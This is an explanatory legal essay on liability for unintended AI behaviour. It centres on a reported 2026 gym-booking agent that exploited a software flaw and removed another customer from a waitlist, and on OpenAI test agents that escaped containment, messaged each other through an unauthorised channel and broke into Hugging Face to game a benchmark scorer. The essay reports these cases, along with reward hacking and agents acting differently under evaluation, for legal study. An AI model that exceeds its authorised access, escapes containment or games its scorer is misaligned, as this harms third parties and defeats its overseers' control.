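# Can law prohibit AI behaviour that nobody intended or foresaw?

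## Unintended and unforeseen behaviour, and the law's tools for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes cause harm that nobody who built, supplied or used them wanted. Most prohibitions are aimed at people who intend what they do, or who at least know the risk they are taking, so they fit such harm badly. A small Australian incident in August 2026 illustrates most of the difficulty. A man the press called Andrew asked his AI assistant to book his gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the assistant found a way round the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. It removed the customer in first place, described this as a test, and told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it could not.

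The assistant was an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions on computers or in the world. Andrew ran it through OpenClaw, a program that connects a language model to websites, calendars, email and payment services. The model was reportedly Anthropic's Claude. The booking software had an ordinary flaw. It did not check whether the person cancelling a place had the right to cancel it. The security organisation AusCERT said in its *Week in review* (2026) that the episode is believed to be Australia's first known autonomous AI cyber attack. The evidence is thin. The story rests on what Andrew told ABC News, and many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. But the legal problem would be the same even if some of the details were wrong.

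### Why trained models do things nobody wrote into them

A conventional program follows rules a programmer wrote. A model such as Claude gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs match examples or earn high scores. The developer chooses the examples and the scoring, but nobody writes the rules the model ends up with, and they may not be the ones the developer intended.

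*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) recounts an experiment that shows how this happens. Researchers trained an image classifier on ten pictures of wolves and ten of huskies, deliberately choosing wolf pictures with snow in the background and husky pictures without it. The classifier learned to detect snow, and it labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Detecting snow and detecting wolves gave the same answers on the training pictures, so a perfect score on them could not have shown which the classifier had learned.

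Training on rewards has the same weakness, with larger consequences once the model can act. The developer lets the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to a high score. But the score is only a proxy for the developer's purpose, so a model can achieve the stated goal while defeating its purpose, which engineers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber-security agency wrote with its partners abroad, gives the example of an agent tasked with keeping a system running as much as possible, which might switch off security updates because they need restarts. The gym agent also achieved its stated goal, since Andrew's position did improve. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a pattern across dozens of incidents in which people set the objective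 and the agents improvised the means, because training towards a goal does not provide human judgment about which means are acceptable.

A model's size also matters. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes abilities that seem to appear suddenly, rather than develop gradually, as developers build larger models. Tools add more possibilities, because an agent that can browse, write code and send requests to a server can combine those steps in an order that nobody has tried. Lawyers and engineers call behaviour emergent when it arises from training, or from interaction with the surroundings, and no one wrote it into the system.

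Commentators disagree about whether this excuses the developer. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think that some failures of neural networks are too complex for anyone to anticipate, and so fall outside what the law can fairly call foreseeable. Abungu replies that the opacity results from engineering decisions, which he calls abstraction choices. He argues that developers trade interpretability and predictability for performance, and should not then plead unpredictability in court. The two positions are partly compatible, because a developer may be unable to predict a particular action and still have chosen to release a system whose actions can't always be predicted.

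### Three levels of foreseeability

Behaviour is unintended if none of the developer, the deployer (whoever puts the system to use) and the user wanted it, and unforeseen if none of them expected it. Unintended behaviour can still be foreseen. For example, a company might release an agent knowing that it takes a forbidden shortcut once in ten thousand tasks. The company wants none of those shortcuts, but it can forecast their number quite well.

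The legal test, foreseeability, is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected harm of this kind. The answer depends heavily on how one describes the harm, and one can describe the gym incident in at least three ways.

- **The exact mechanism.** A model probes one gym's software, finds that the cancellation command lacks a check, and tries the command on whoever is first in the queue. It is hard to believe that anyone at Anthropic or OpenClaw, or Andrew himself, could have predicted this.
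- **The type of harm.** An agent working for one customer alters another customer's record. This is a fair guess for anyone who gives an agent access to a shared booking system. The guidance had already described agents altering data and deleting records, though its authors had in mind an organisation that gives its own agent too many permissions.
- **The general risk.** Agents reach goals through loopholes. This was in print. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had released their guidance on 1 May 2026, three months before the gym story. On 11 August the Directorate wrote that the incident illustrated the very risks the guidance had identified.

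So the specific mechanism of the removal was almost unforeseeable, though the general risk was obvious. Abungu expects litigants to exploit this difference, with plaintiffs describing the danger in general terms and defendants describing the particular chain of events.

Courts considered this argument long before AI. In 1958 Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and he was severely burned. Because the experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion, the Scottish courts rejected his claim. The House of Lords reversed them in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children play, and Lord Reid held that it was no defence that a "known source of danger" had behaved unpredictably. The High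 Court of Australia had taken a similar approach in *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), which Legal Helpdesk Lawyers summarise, holding it sufficient that a consequence "of the same general character" was reasonably foreseeable.

These cases favour asking whether the type of harm was foreseeable, but defendants still have an argument. Lord Reid accepted that a new and unexpected factor, such as a ceiling that collapses and upsets a tea urn, might displace the defendant's fault as the cause. A developer will argue that the missing check in the gym's software was such a factor. The lamp seems a better comparison, since people already knew that agents could cause this sort of trouble. American law is less settled. Abungu reports that a claim there can fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, even when some harm was foreseeable.

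### The tools, tried on the gym

Most serious crimes have a fault element, a state of mind that the prosecutor must prove, such as intention, knowledge, recklessness (seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway) or, less often, negligence. Two offences in Australia's Criminal Code come close to covering the gym case. The Parliament of Australia's *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets* summarises section 478.1 as covering anyone who knowingly and intentionally causes unauthorised access to restricted data, or unauthorised modification of it. Section 477.2, as quoted in Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Modification Of Data To Cause Impairment*, requires that the person know the modification is unauthorised and be reckless about whether it impairs access to data. The physical element of these offences is easy to show. Under the definition that the Council of Europe reproduces, a modification is unauthorised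 if the person is not entitled to cause it, and a gym member is not entitled to delete a rival's place just because the server allows it. But the state of mind is missing, because the agent is not a legal person and cannot stand trial, and Andrew, by his own account, learned of the removal afterwards.

Negligence makes people pay for harm that they cause by failing to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes express this standard as a formula. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi set it out, a person is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L the size of the loss and B the burden of preventing it. If, to use invented figures, one booking request in a thousand makes a stranger lose a place worth $20, the expected loss is two cents a request, which may be less than the nuisance to Andrew of approving each step. For a developer whose agents handle a hundred million such requests,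 the expected loss is $2 million, and the precaution may be a single change to the software. Failing to take precautions can therefore be negligent for the developer even when it is reasonable for the user. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would add the social utility of AI, U, to the right-hand side, so that P × L must exceed B + U, which makes negligence harder to prove. A more basic problem for the removed gym-goer is that courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for a loss that involves no injury or damage to property, and a place in a queue is a very slight loss.

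Under strict liability, the victim has to prove the harm and its cause, and the defendant pays however careful it was. Many legal systems apply this rule to the keepers of animals and motor vehicles. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that strict liability still depends partly on foreseeability, because the law attaches it to a source of danger that someone can recognise and control. They also fear that calling all AI dangerous would stifle innovation, and would prefer a compensation fund, paid for at least partly by the industry, for victims who cannot win in court. Their doctrinal point has less force against a rule limited to agents with access to other people's systems. Such agents have been a recognisable source of danger since May 2026 at the latest, even if nobody can predict what a particular agent will do next.

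Product law depends less on conduct than on the product supplied. A product defect is a failing in a product's making, design or warnings that makes its producer liable for the harm it causes. In the gym case, several products might be defective. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, criticised OpenClaw's design, telling Information Age that it gives a model tools and multi-step planning without strong guardrails. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, answered that any comparable program could have done the same, and that the latest models from leading laboratories usually refuse such behaviour, which shifts attention to the choice of model. The booking software is arguably the most defective product, because it didn't check who was cancelling what.

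The remaining tools do not require a victim to bring a claim. A behavioural ban forbids certain actions by a system, whatever anyone intended. The gym agent plainly broke one such rule, "an agent must not alter another person's record without authority". An agent cannot pay a fine, so the ban still has to name a person or company that answers for the breach. A duty to report requires someone to tell an authority what happened. Andrew had his agent email the software provider, and the public found out because he spoke to a broadcaster. A less candid user could have kept the better place and said nothing.

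### Forbidding and charging

A prohibition and a liability rule can apply to the same event but have different effects. Liability lets the activity continue as long as someone pays for the damage. If each lost gym place costs $20 in compensation, a company can treat it as a running expense, and if the agents are useful enough, this may be the right result. A prohibition is meant to stop the activity even if the company is willing to pay, through criminal penalties, orders to stop or withdrawal from the market. In practice the difference is less clear, because a company can budget for a small fine as easily as for damages, and a large enough damages award can force it to drop a product.

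The two also differ in how much the lawmaker must know beforehand. A court can decide after the accident that a type of harm was foreseeable. Criminal law generally follows the principle of no crime without law, which requires the legislature to describe the forbidden conduct before anyone commits it. The legislature can still ban behaviour it did not foresee if it describes the type of harm. For example, a legislator could have banned unauthorised changes to other people's records without imagining the gym incident. A narrower rule against sending a cancellation command with another member's number would have come too late for the gym and would miss the next incident. A broader rule against unacceptable shortcuts would cover every incident but give developers no useful guidance.

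### Four questions for any such rule

To prohibit unforeseen behaviour, a lawmaker has to define it. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions do not explicitly outline. That is clear enough as an explanation, but a law prohibiting such actions would outlaw most of what people use agents for, since the point of an agent is that nobody has to spell out the steps. Axios notes that the persistence behind the gym incident also helped Claude make a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. A workable definition has to depend on the harm or the lack of authority, not on whether the behaviour was surprising.

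Such behaviour may be hard to detect. Andrew knew what had happened because the agent told him. The guidance warns that agents may behave differently under evaluation (a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do), so a test that finds no problems before release offers limited reassurance.

Andrew Kay of the security firm Illumio attributed the gym incident to the user's goal, the agent's autonomy and the software's broken authorisation. A different party is responsible for each of these factors, and each party can blame the other two.

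A liability rule can also discourage developers from looking for harmful behaviour. Some liability arises, or increases, only if the company knew of the danger. Under such a rule, a developer that searches its agents' logs and finds that they cancelled strangers' bookings is in a worse legal position than a competitor that never opened its logs. Strict liability gives the competitor no such advantage, because ignorance is no defence. Andrew's legal position also changed when he learned from his agent's message that it could remove other people from the list. If he had then asked it to move him up again, a prosecutor could have used the message to show that he knew what it might do.

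## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: crimes that need intent

A month before the gym incident, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, owned the agents and was testing them. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to break in, and nobody there knew about it for about a week. A person who did the same would probably face prosecution, so the incident is a good test of whether a crime that requires intention can cover behaviour that no human intended.

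### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that asks a model to exploit each of hundreds of real software flaws. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the filters that keep its public products from attempting high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain them.

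The isolation failed. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, found that 1,200 agents, each a separate running copy of a model, had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them later joined the attack. Copies of a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, with help from copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

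Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, and the company admitted its part on 21 July.

According to early accounts, including OpenAI's, the agents were after the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that it would accept those answers. OpenAI added in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the agents gained nothing. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack might not be allowed, including one that called it "arguably unauthorized"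 and continued.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests, and it found that Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake. The test environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they were not. A model told this might mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, judging by their reasoning, did not make that mistake. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and might never have found out if Anthropic had not checked.

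### The American hacking offence, element by element

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the United States Code. A person commits its simplest offence, in section 1030(a)(2), by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information. The day after OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, in Above the Law, compared the announcement with the statute and found nearly every element in OpenAI's own words.

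Access to a protected computer is easy to prove. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet counts as a protected computer, and running code on someone's server is access under any interpretation.

There is also little doubt that the access was unauthorised, since Hugging Face had not given OpenAI's agents permission to enter its servers. The difficult American cases instead concern people who misuse a system they are allowed to enter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), for example, the Supreme Court narrowed the law in favour of a police officer who had sold information from a database he could lawfully search.

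Section 1030(a)(2) requires no harm beyond obtaining information, and OpenAI has admitted that the agents obtained some. Other parts of the Act require damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines the agents compromised, replace its passwords and keys, and hire forensic specialists.

On the remaining element, intention, Above the Law argues that the models were trying to get into Hugging Face on purpose, and that the statute requires nothing more. It draws on *The Phantom Agent*, a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who treat intent as a way to assign responsibility without settling whether a machine has a mind. Laurie Voss, a software developer who read widely in the legal commentary, objects in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (2026) that the intention has to belong to a defendant. The Act applies to "whoever" does the forbidden thing, and these models, like the gym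 agent, cannot stand trial. Above the Law reaches a similar conclusion, conceding that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they committed no crime.

To attribute the model's purpose to the company, prosecutors could try two established ways of holding one party responsible for what another does, but neither fits well. First, a man who sets his dog on a neighbour is guilty of the attack because the dog is only his instrument, but he must have wanted the attack. Second, an American company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose views Voss reports, points out that models are not employees. He compares a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough with customers at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents look more like the first bouncer, because they pursued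 the goal OpenAI had set them by means OpenAI had forbidden. If they had been employees, the company would have been in serious legal trouble.

A prosecutor might instead try wilful blindness, the rule that a person who consciously avoids confirming a fact can count as knowing it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, suggests that this rule could matter for an organisation that releases capable agents and deliberately avoids asking how they get their results. But the evidence against OpenAI is that its staff looked at warning signs and misjudged them, as described below.

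### Recklessness, and the access that must come first

Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor would have a better case under section 1030(a)(5)(B), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage as a result. They think the prosecutor could argue that OpenAI consciously disregarded a known risk. OpenAI switched off the safeguards on a model that was very good at hacking, told it to hack and left it some connection to the outside world.

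This is a plausible account of recklessness, but the offence requires recklessness only about the damage. The access must still be intentional, both for this offence and for the related one that covers purely accidental damage.

| Offence | Fault about the access or transmission | Fault about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional access | None |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A): damage by sending code | Knowing transmission | Intention to damage |
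| Section 1030(a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional access | Recklessness |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intentional access | None |

It is not a federal crime to carelessly let something break into a computer. Cohen and colleagues recommend that companies prepare a defence against a charge of recklessness by recording each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it. That is probably good advice, though the record would also prove which risks the company knew about.

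They rely on two precedents. The first is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers at universities, government offices and military sites. It caused far more disruption than he had wanted. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he intended the access but not that he intended the damage. Like OpenAI's agents, his program needed no further direction once it was running.

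The two cases differ on access. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built an environment to prevent its agents from doing so. OpenAI did mean its agents to attack the software in the test, but it was entitled to have that software attacked. Criminal law transfers an intention from one victim to another when, for example, someone shoots at an enemy and hits a bystander. But a person who shoots at a practice target and hits a bystander has no criminal intention to transfer, however careless the shot.

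In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia held that a claimant had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car's system. Porsche, however, had chosen to send the update. The ruling also concerned what a civil claimant must allege at the start of a case, which is much less than a prosecutor must prove at trial. OpenAI's case differs from both precedents because the entry itself was accidental, whereas those defendants deliberately entered a computer and accidentally harmed it.

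In a newer case involving more similar technology, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts, with their permission, to shop for them. According to Alston & Bird, the judge granted a preliminary injunction largely because the access continued after Amazon had expressly forbidden it, without asking whether a human had directed each visit. The appeals court has suspended the injunction while it considers the appeal. If the reasoning is upheld, a company that keeps running an agent after the victim has complained will find it hard to deny that the access is intentional. But Perplexity had sent its agent to Amazon on purpose, and Hugging Face had no chance to complain to OpenAI, because neither company knew whose agents were involved.

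### How much OpenAI could have foreseen

According to Alston & Bird, the hardest case for a prosecutor is an agent that does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Earlier incidents, disabled safety controls or ignored warnings could change the analysis, they add, and OpenAI had some of each.

On 11 May, two months before the break-in, sixteen researchers, some of them at OpenAI, published the paper that introduced ExploitGym. Voss reports its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model captured 210 of the "flags" that prove a successful attack, but only 120 counted, because in the other 90 cases (43%) it had exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. The researchers also ran the model with OpenAI's normal filters switched on. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of attempts, and in the rest it never got beyond looking around. OpenAI therefore had evidence,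 already published, that its models strayed from the assigned target and that the safeguards it left off in July would have stopped them.

The paper did not quite predict the break-in, because finding the wrong flaw in a test problem is quite different from attacking another company. Of the three levels of foreseeability, published work had covered the general risk but not the exact route. It is debatable whether the type of harm was foreseeable from the paper alone.

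OpenAI had other warning signs besides the paper. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message channel and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The security team repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed within days. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message channel or understand what it meant. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

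By July, anyone who had all of this information could have foreseen this type of harm, an intrusion into somebody else's system. That makes a fairly strong case for negligence. Recklessness is harder to show, because the knowledge was scattered among people who had not put it together. Intention is harder still. Criminal lawyers usually treat people as knowing the result of their actions if they were practically certain it would follow, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have been close to certain that its agents would attack Hugging Face.

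That defence gets weaker with each incident. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a note by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, predicts that the next organisation in this position will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences. A company that saw its containment fail and then repeated the same test with the same containment would be much closer to knowledge. It would still probably fall short of intention unless a break-in was almost inevitable.

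### Rogue AI or human error

Commentators disagreed about what kind of event this was. Some said it showed more autonomy than any hacking operation by a language model seen before. They read it as a case of "rogue AI", in which the agents chose their own target, divided the work among themselves and continued after some of them had noted that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI called the break-in a warning shot and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

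Others called it human hubris. On this view, the agents did roughly what their training and circumstances encouraged. People chose to leave the filters off and decided that the June alert did not justify stopping. OpenAI also gave the agents a very large amount of computing power to spend on problems that may have had no solution. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI's investigators also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their environment, which may have made them more likely to do so in July.

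OpenAI's defenders compare the test to a car crash test. Engineers who remove a car's brakes for a crash test do not commit a crime when the car crashes, and reducing a model's refusals is standard practice for finding out how dangerous it could be. The comparison is fair for the filters but less helpful for the containment, because an engineer who learned that test cars had been leaving the track would be expected to fix the fence properly before sending out another.

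Both readings contain a good deal of truth, and Cohen and colleagues maintain that either would support liability under the CFAA, but neither seems sufficient on its own. If the agents were rogue, they broke in intentionally, but they cannot be prosecuted. If humans were at fault, there is a defendant, but one that was only careless, and careless access is not an offence under the Act. To convict, a prosecutor would have to attribute the agents' intention to that defendant, and American law has no accepted rule for doing so.

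### The civil claim, the executive order and the British gap

Under section 1030(g) of the CFAA, anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" of the Act can also sue. Cohen and colleagues think that a company in Hugging Face's position could argue recklessness or foreseeability. A civil claimant faces a lower standard of proof but must still show a violation, so the lack of intent is an obstacle here too. The subsection also excludes claims for negligent design of software, which would be the most natural complaint. A victim may do better outside the Act, with an ordinary negligence claim or under the strict liability that Weil favours.

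The federal government had signalled before the incident that it wanted more prosecutions. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing section 1030 against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. It specifically mentions people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully, if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. Cohen and colleagues believe that this exposes companies to risks that did not exist a few months earlier. The practical risk may well have grown, since prosecutors have considerable discretion over which cases to bring. But the order did not change the offences. Alston & Bird note that it creates no new cause of action and does not extend the Act. A president could not remove the intent requirement by order in any case. The order's wording also fits someone who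 sends an agent to steal data better than it fits a laboratory whose agents were cheating on a test.

British law has a similar gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya doubt that anyone at OpenAI did. Section 3 also covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the defendant knows that the act is unauthorised, much like the Australian offence in the gym case. Mishcon de Reya ask whether Parliament should make it a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of real-world cyber harm. The fault would then lie in the decision to release the system, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

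### What followed

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued OpenAI. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Few hacking victims have a defendant that is so easy to sue. OpenAI identified itself, published its decision to reduce the safeguards and could easily afford to pay damages.

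On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that was not involved in the incident, filed the first lawsuit over it. LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws. It alleges that OpenAI violated the state's hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST wants a court order, not damages. To show that it was itself injured, LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others about the break-in.

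LASST's case has two advantages over a federal one. The Californian offence covers a person who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed, which describes a company running agents better than "accesses" does. And since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges "actual knowledge" or "willful blindness" by employees or officers. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

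State governments began with letters and subpoenas. On 3 August, Iowa's Attorney General announced that 15 states were demanding an explanation from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The group also told the company to preserve its records. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. California opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena soon afterwards. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that by early November Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier, had also opened an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories together.

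California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November, apparently the first state to do so. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an old civil wrong that covers conduct endangering the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and one of 80 known incidents. By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI's agents had also got into government websites in Australia. The company answers that it has been open about the problem and that the state is singling it out for something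 every major laboratory has found.

Bonta's approach largely avoids the problem of intent that arises with the hacking offences, because he does not have to prove that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, both of which would have been decisions by people at the company. The court had not ruled on any of this when Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) appeared on 17 November. News reports of the suit mentioned no criminal charge against OpenAI or its employees, four months after Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement.

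## Rylands v Fletcher: strict liability for dangerous things that escape

The hacking offences are a poor fit for OpenAI because nobody there meant its agents to break out. In Rylands v Fletcher, decided in the 1860s, English judges held a reservoir owner liable for an escape of water regardless of what he had intended or how careful he had been.

John Rylands needed a reservoir for the steam engines at his cotton mill in Lancashire. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) recounts that the diggers found five blocked mineshafts in the reservoir bed. Nobody knew that the shafts were poorly filled or that they joined old tunnels leading to a mine owned by a man named Fletcher. Water broke into the mine in 1860 and again in 1861. The inspector of mines warned Fletcher against continuing to work the mine, and he closed it.

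Fletcher sued for negligence. The first court rejected the claim because Rylands had hired an engineer and contractors and knew nothing of the tunnels. Fletcher then argued that Rylands should pay even without fault, and in 1866 Mr Justice Blackburn agreed. He held that anyone who collects on his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it at his peril and is liable for the damage that naturally follows. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, adding that the use of the land had to be "non-natural", which later judges took to mean out of the ordinary. Blackburn did not think he was making new law. A reservoir had burst in 1864 and killed 238 people, and in the House of Lords case *Transco Plc v Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham thought the judges must have had that danger vividly in mind.

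The Hugging Face break-in is fairly similar to Rylands. OpenAI also relied on a container with a hidden flaw, and what it kept inside escaped and harmed a stranger.

### Which surprises excuse the owner

Blackburn's words could make an owner liable for any consequence, however strange, but the House of Lords set a limit in *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993). Eastern Counties Leather, a tannery, degreased pelts with a solvent called PCE. Until 1976 its workers regularly spilled small amounts on the concrete floor. At least 3,200 litres sank into the chalk and travelled 1.3 miles to a borehole that the Cambridge Water Company bought in September 1976. The pollution was discovered only in 1983. The water company could no longer supply water from the borehole because of standards introduced after the spills.

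The trial judge found that a reasonable supervisor in 1976 would have expected the solvent to evaporate. The only harm he could have foreseen was that fumes from a large spill might overcome somebody. The Court of Appeal nevertheless awarded the water company just over £1 million plus interest. The House of Lords reversed that decision, holding that a defendant is liable under *Rylands* only if it could have foreseen damage of the relevant type.

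As in *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but the way it happens need not be. If the tannery could have foreseen polluting somebody's water, the odd route through the chalk would have been no defence, and neither would proof that its workers were careful. The rule now differs from negligence only in that a careful defendant is also liable once the type of harm is foreseeable. An intrusion into somebody else's system would probably count as foreseeable under the *Cambridge Water* test, since OpenAI had received enough warnings by July 2026.

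A British company in Hugging Face's position would still face other obstacles. According to Estates Gazette, the Lords in *Cambridge Water* thought that Parliament, rather than the courts, should generally impose strict liability for high-risk operations. Ten years later, in *Transco*, a pipe serving 66 flats leaked unnoticed until the water washed away the embankment under a gas main. The gas company lost because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land. The Lords also confined claims under the rule to people with an interest in land, so a company complaining of compromised servers would hardly qualify. Lord Bingham observed that few if any claimants had succeeded on *Rylands* alone in 60 years, and that Australia's High Court had merged the rule into negligence in 1994. He kept it for England because he thought that in some cases, however few, it is just to make someone pay without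 fault.

The barrister writing for UK Human Rights Blog thinks an agent able to conspire with other agents fits Blackburn's phrase. He sees a case for a new strict liability rule, because a victim may be unable to show what went wrong inside the model. But he expects judges to rely on negligence instead, perhaps helped by trespass to goods, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. In 2026 an English court used that claim against Saudi Arabia for planting spyware on a critic's phones, though Saudi Arabia acted deliberately.

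### Explosives, tigers and frontier models

In the United States, *Rylands* survives mainly as a rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Section 20 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that courts often follow, sets out the rule. It covers an activity that is not in common usage and that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists the doctrine among four sources of liability that AI systems are likely to trigger. Training or releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, meets some of the *Restatement*'s conditions better than others.

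The rule covers physical harm, meaning injury to people and damage to land or tangible objects. It doesn't cover a lost gym booking or, on the usual view, a copied code repository. It would matter if an agent shut down a hospital's equipment, or if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

**The risk must be highly significant.** Courts consider likelihood and severity together, so a small chance of a very large disaster can be enough. Developers' published warnings about their own models would be useful evidence for a claimant.

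**Danger despite reasonable care.** The Restatement asks how dangerous an activity is when *all* actors take reasonable care. If a developer argues that good safeguards make the model safe, it may be asked why its own safeguards failed. If it argues that nobody knows how to prevent such accidents, it nearly concedes that the model is dangerous despite reasonable care. It has a better answer when the harm came from a misuser, because a criminal who tricks a model into helping him is not taking reasonable care. American courts have refused on similar grounds to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous.

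**Uncommon usage.** The Restatement's commentary counts gas mains as common because they reach most homes, even though a single company may run them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is probably common too, even though only a handful of companies train frontier models. That reasoning does not cover an unreleased prototype being tested with its hacking safeguards off, so testing of the kind that went wrong in July is the best candidate for strict liability, provided that the harm is physical.

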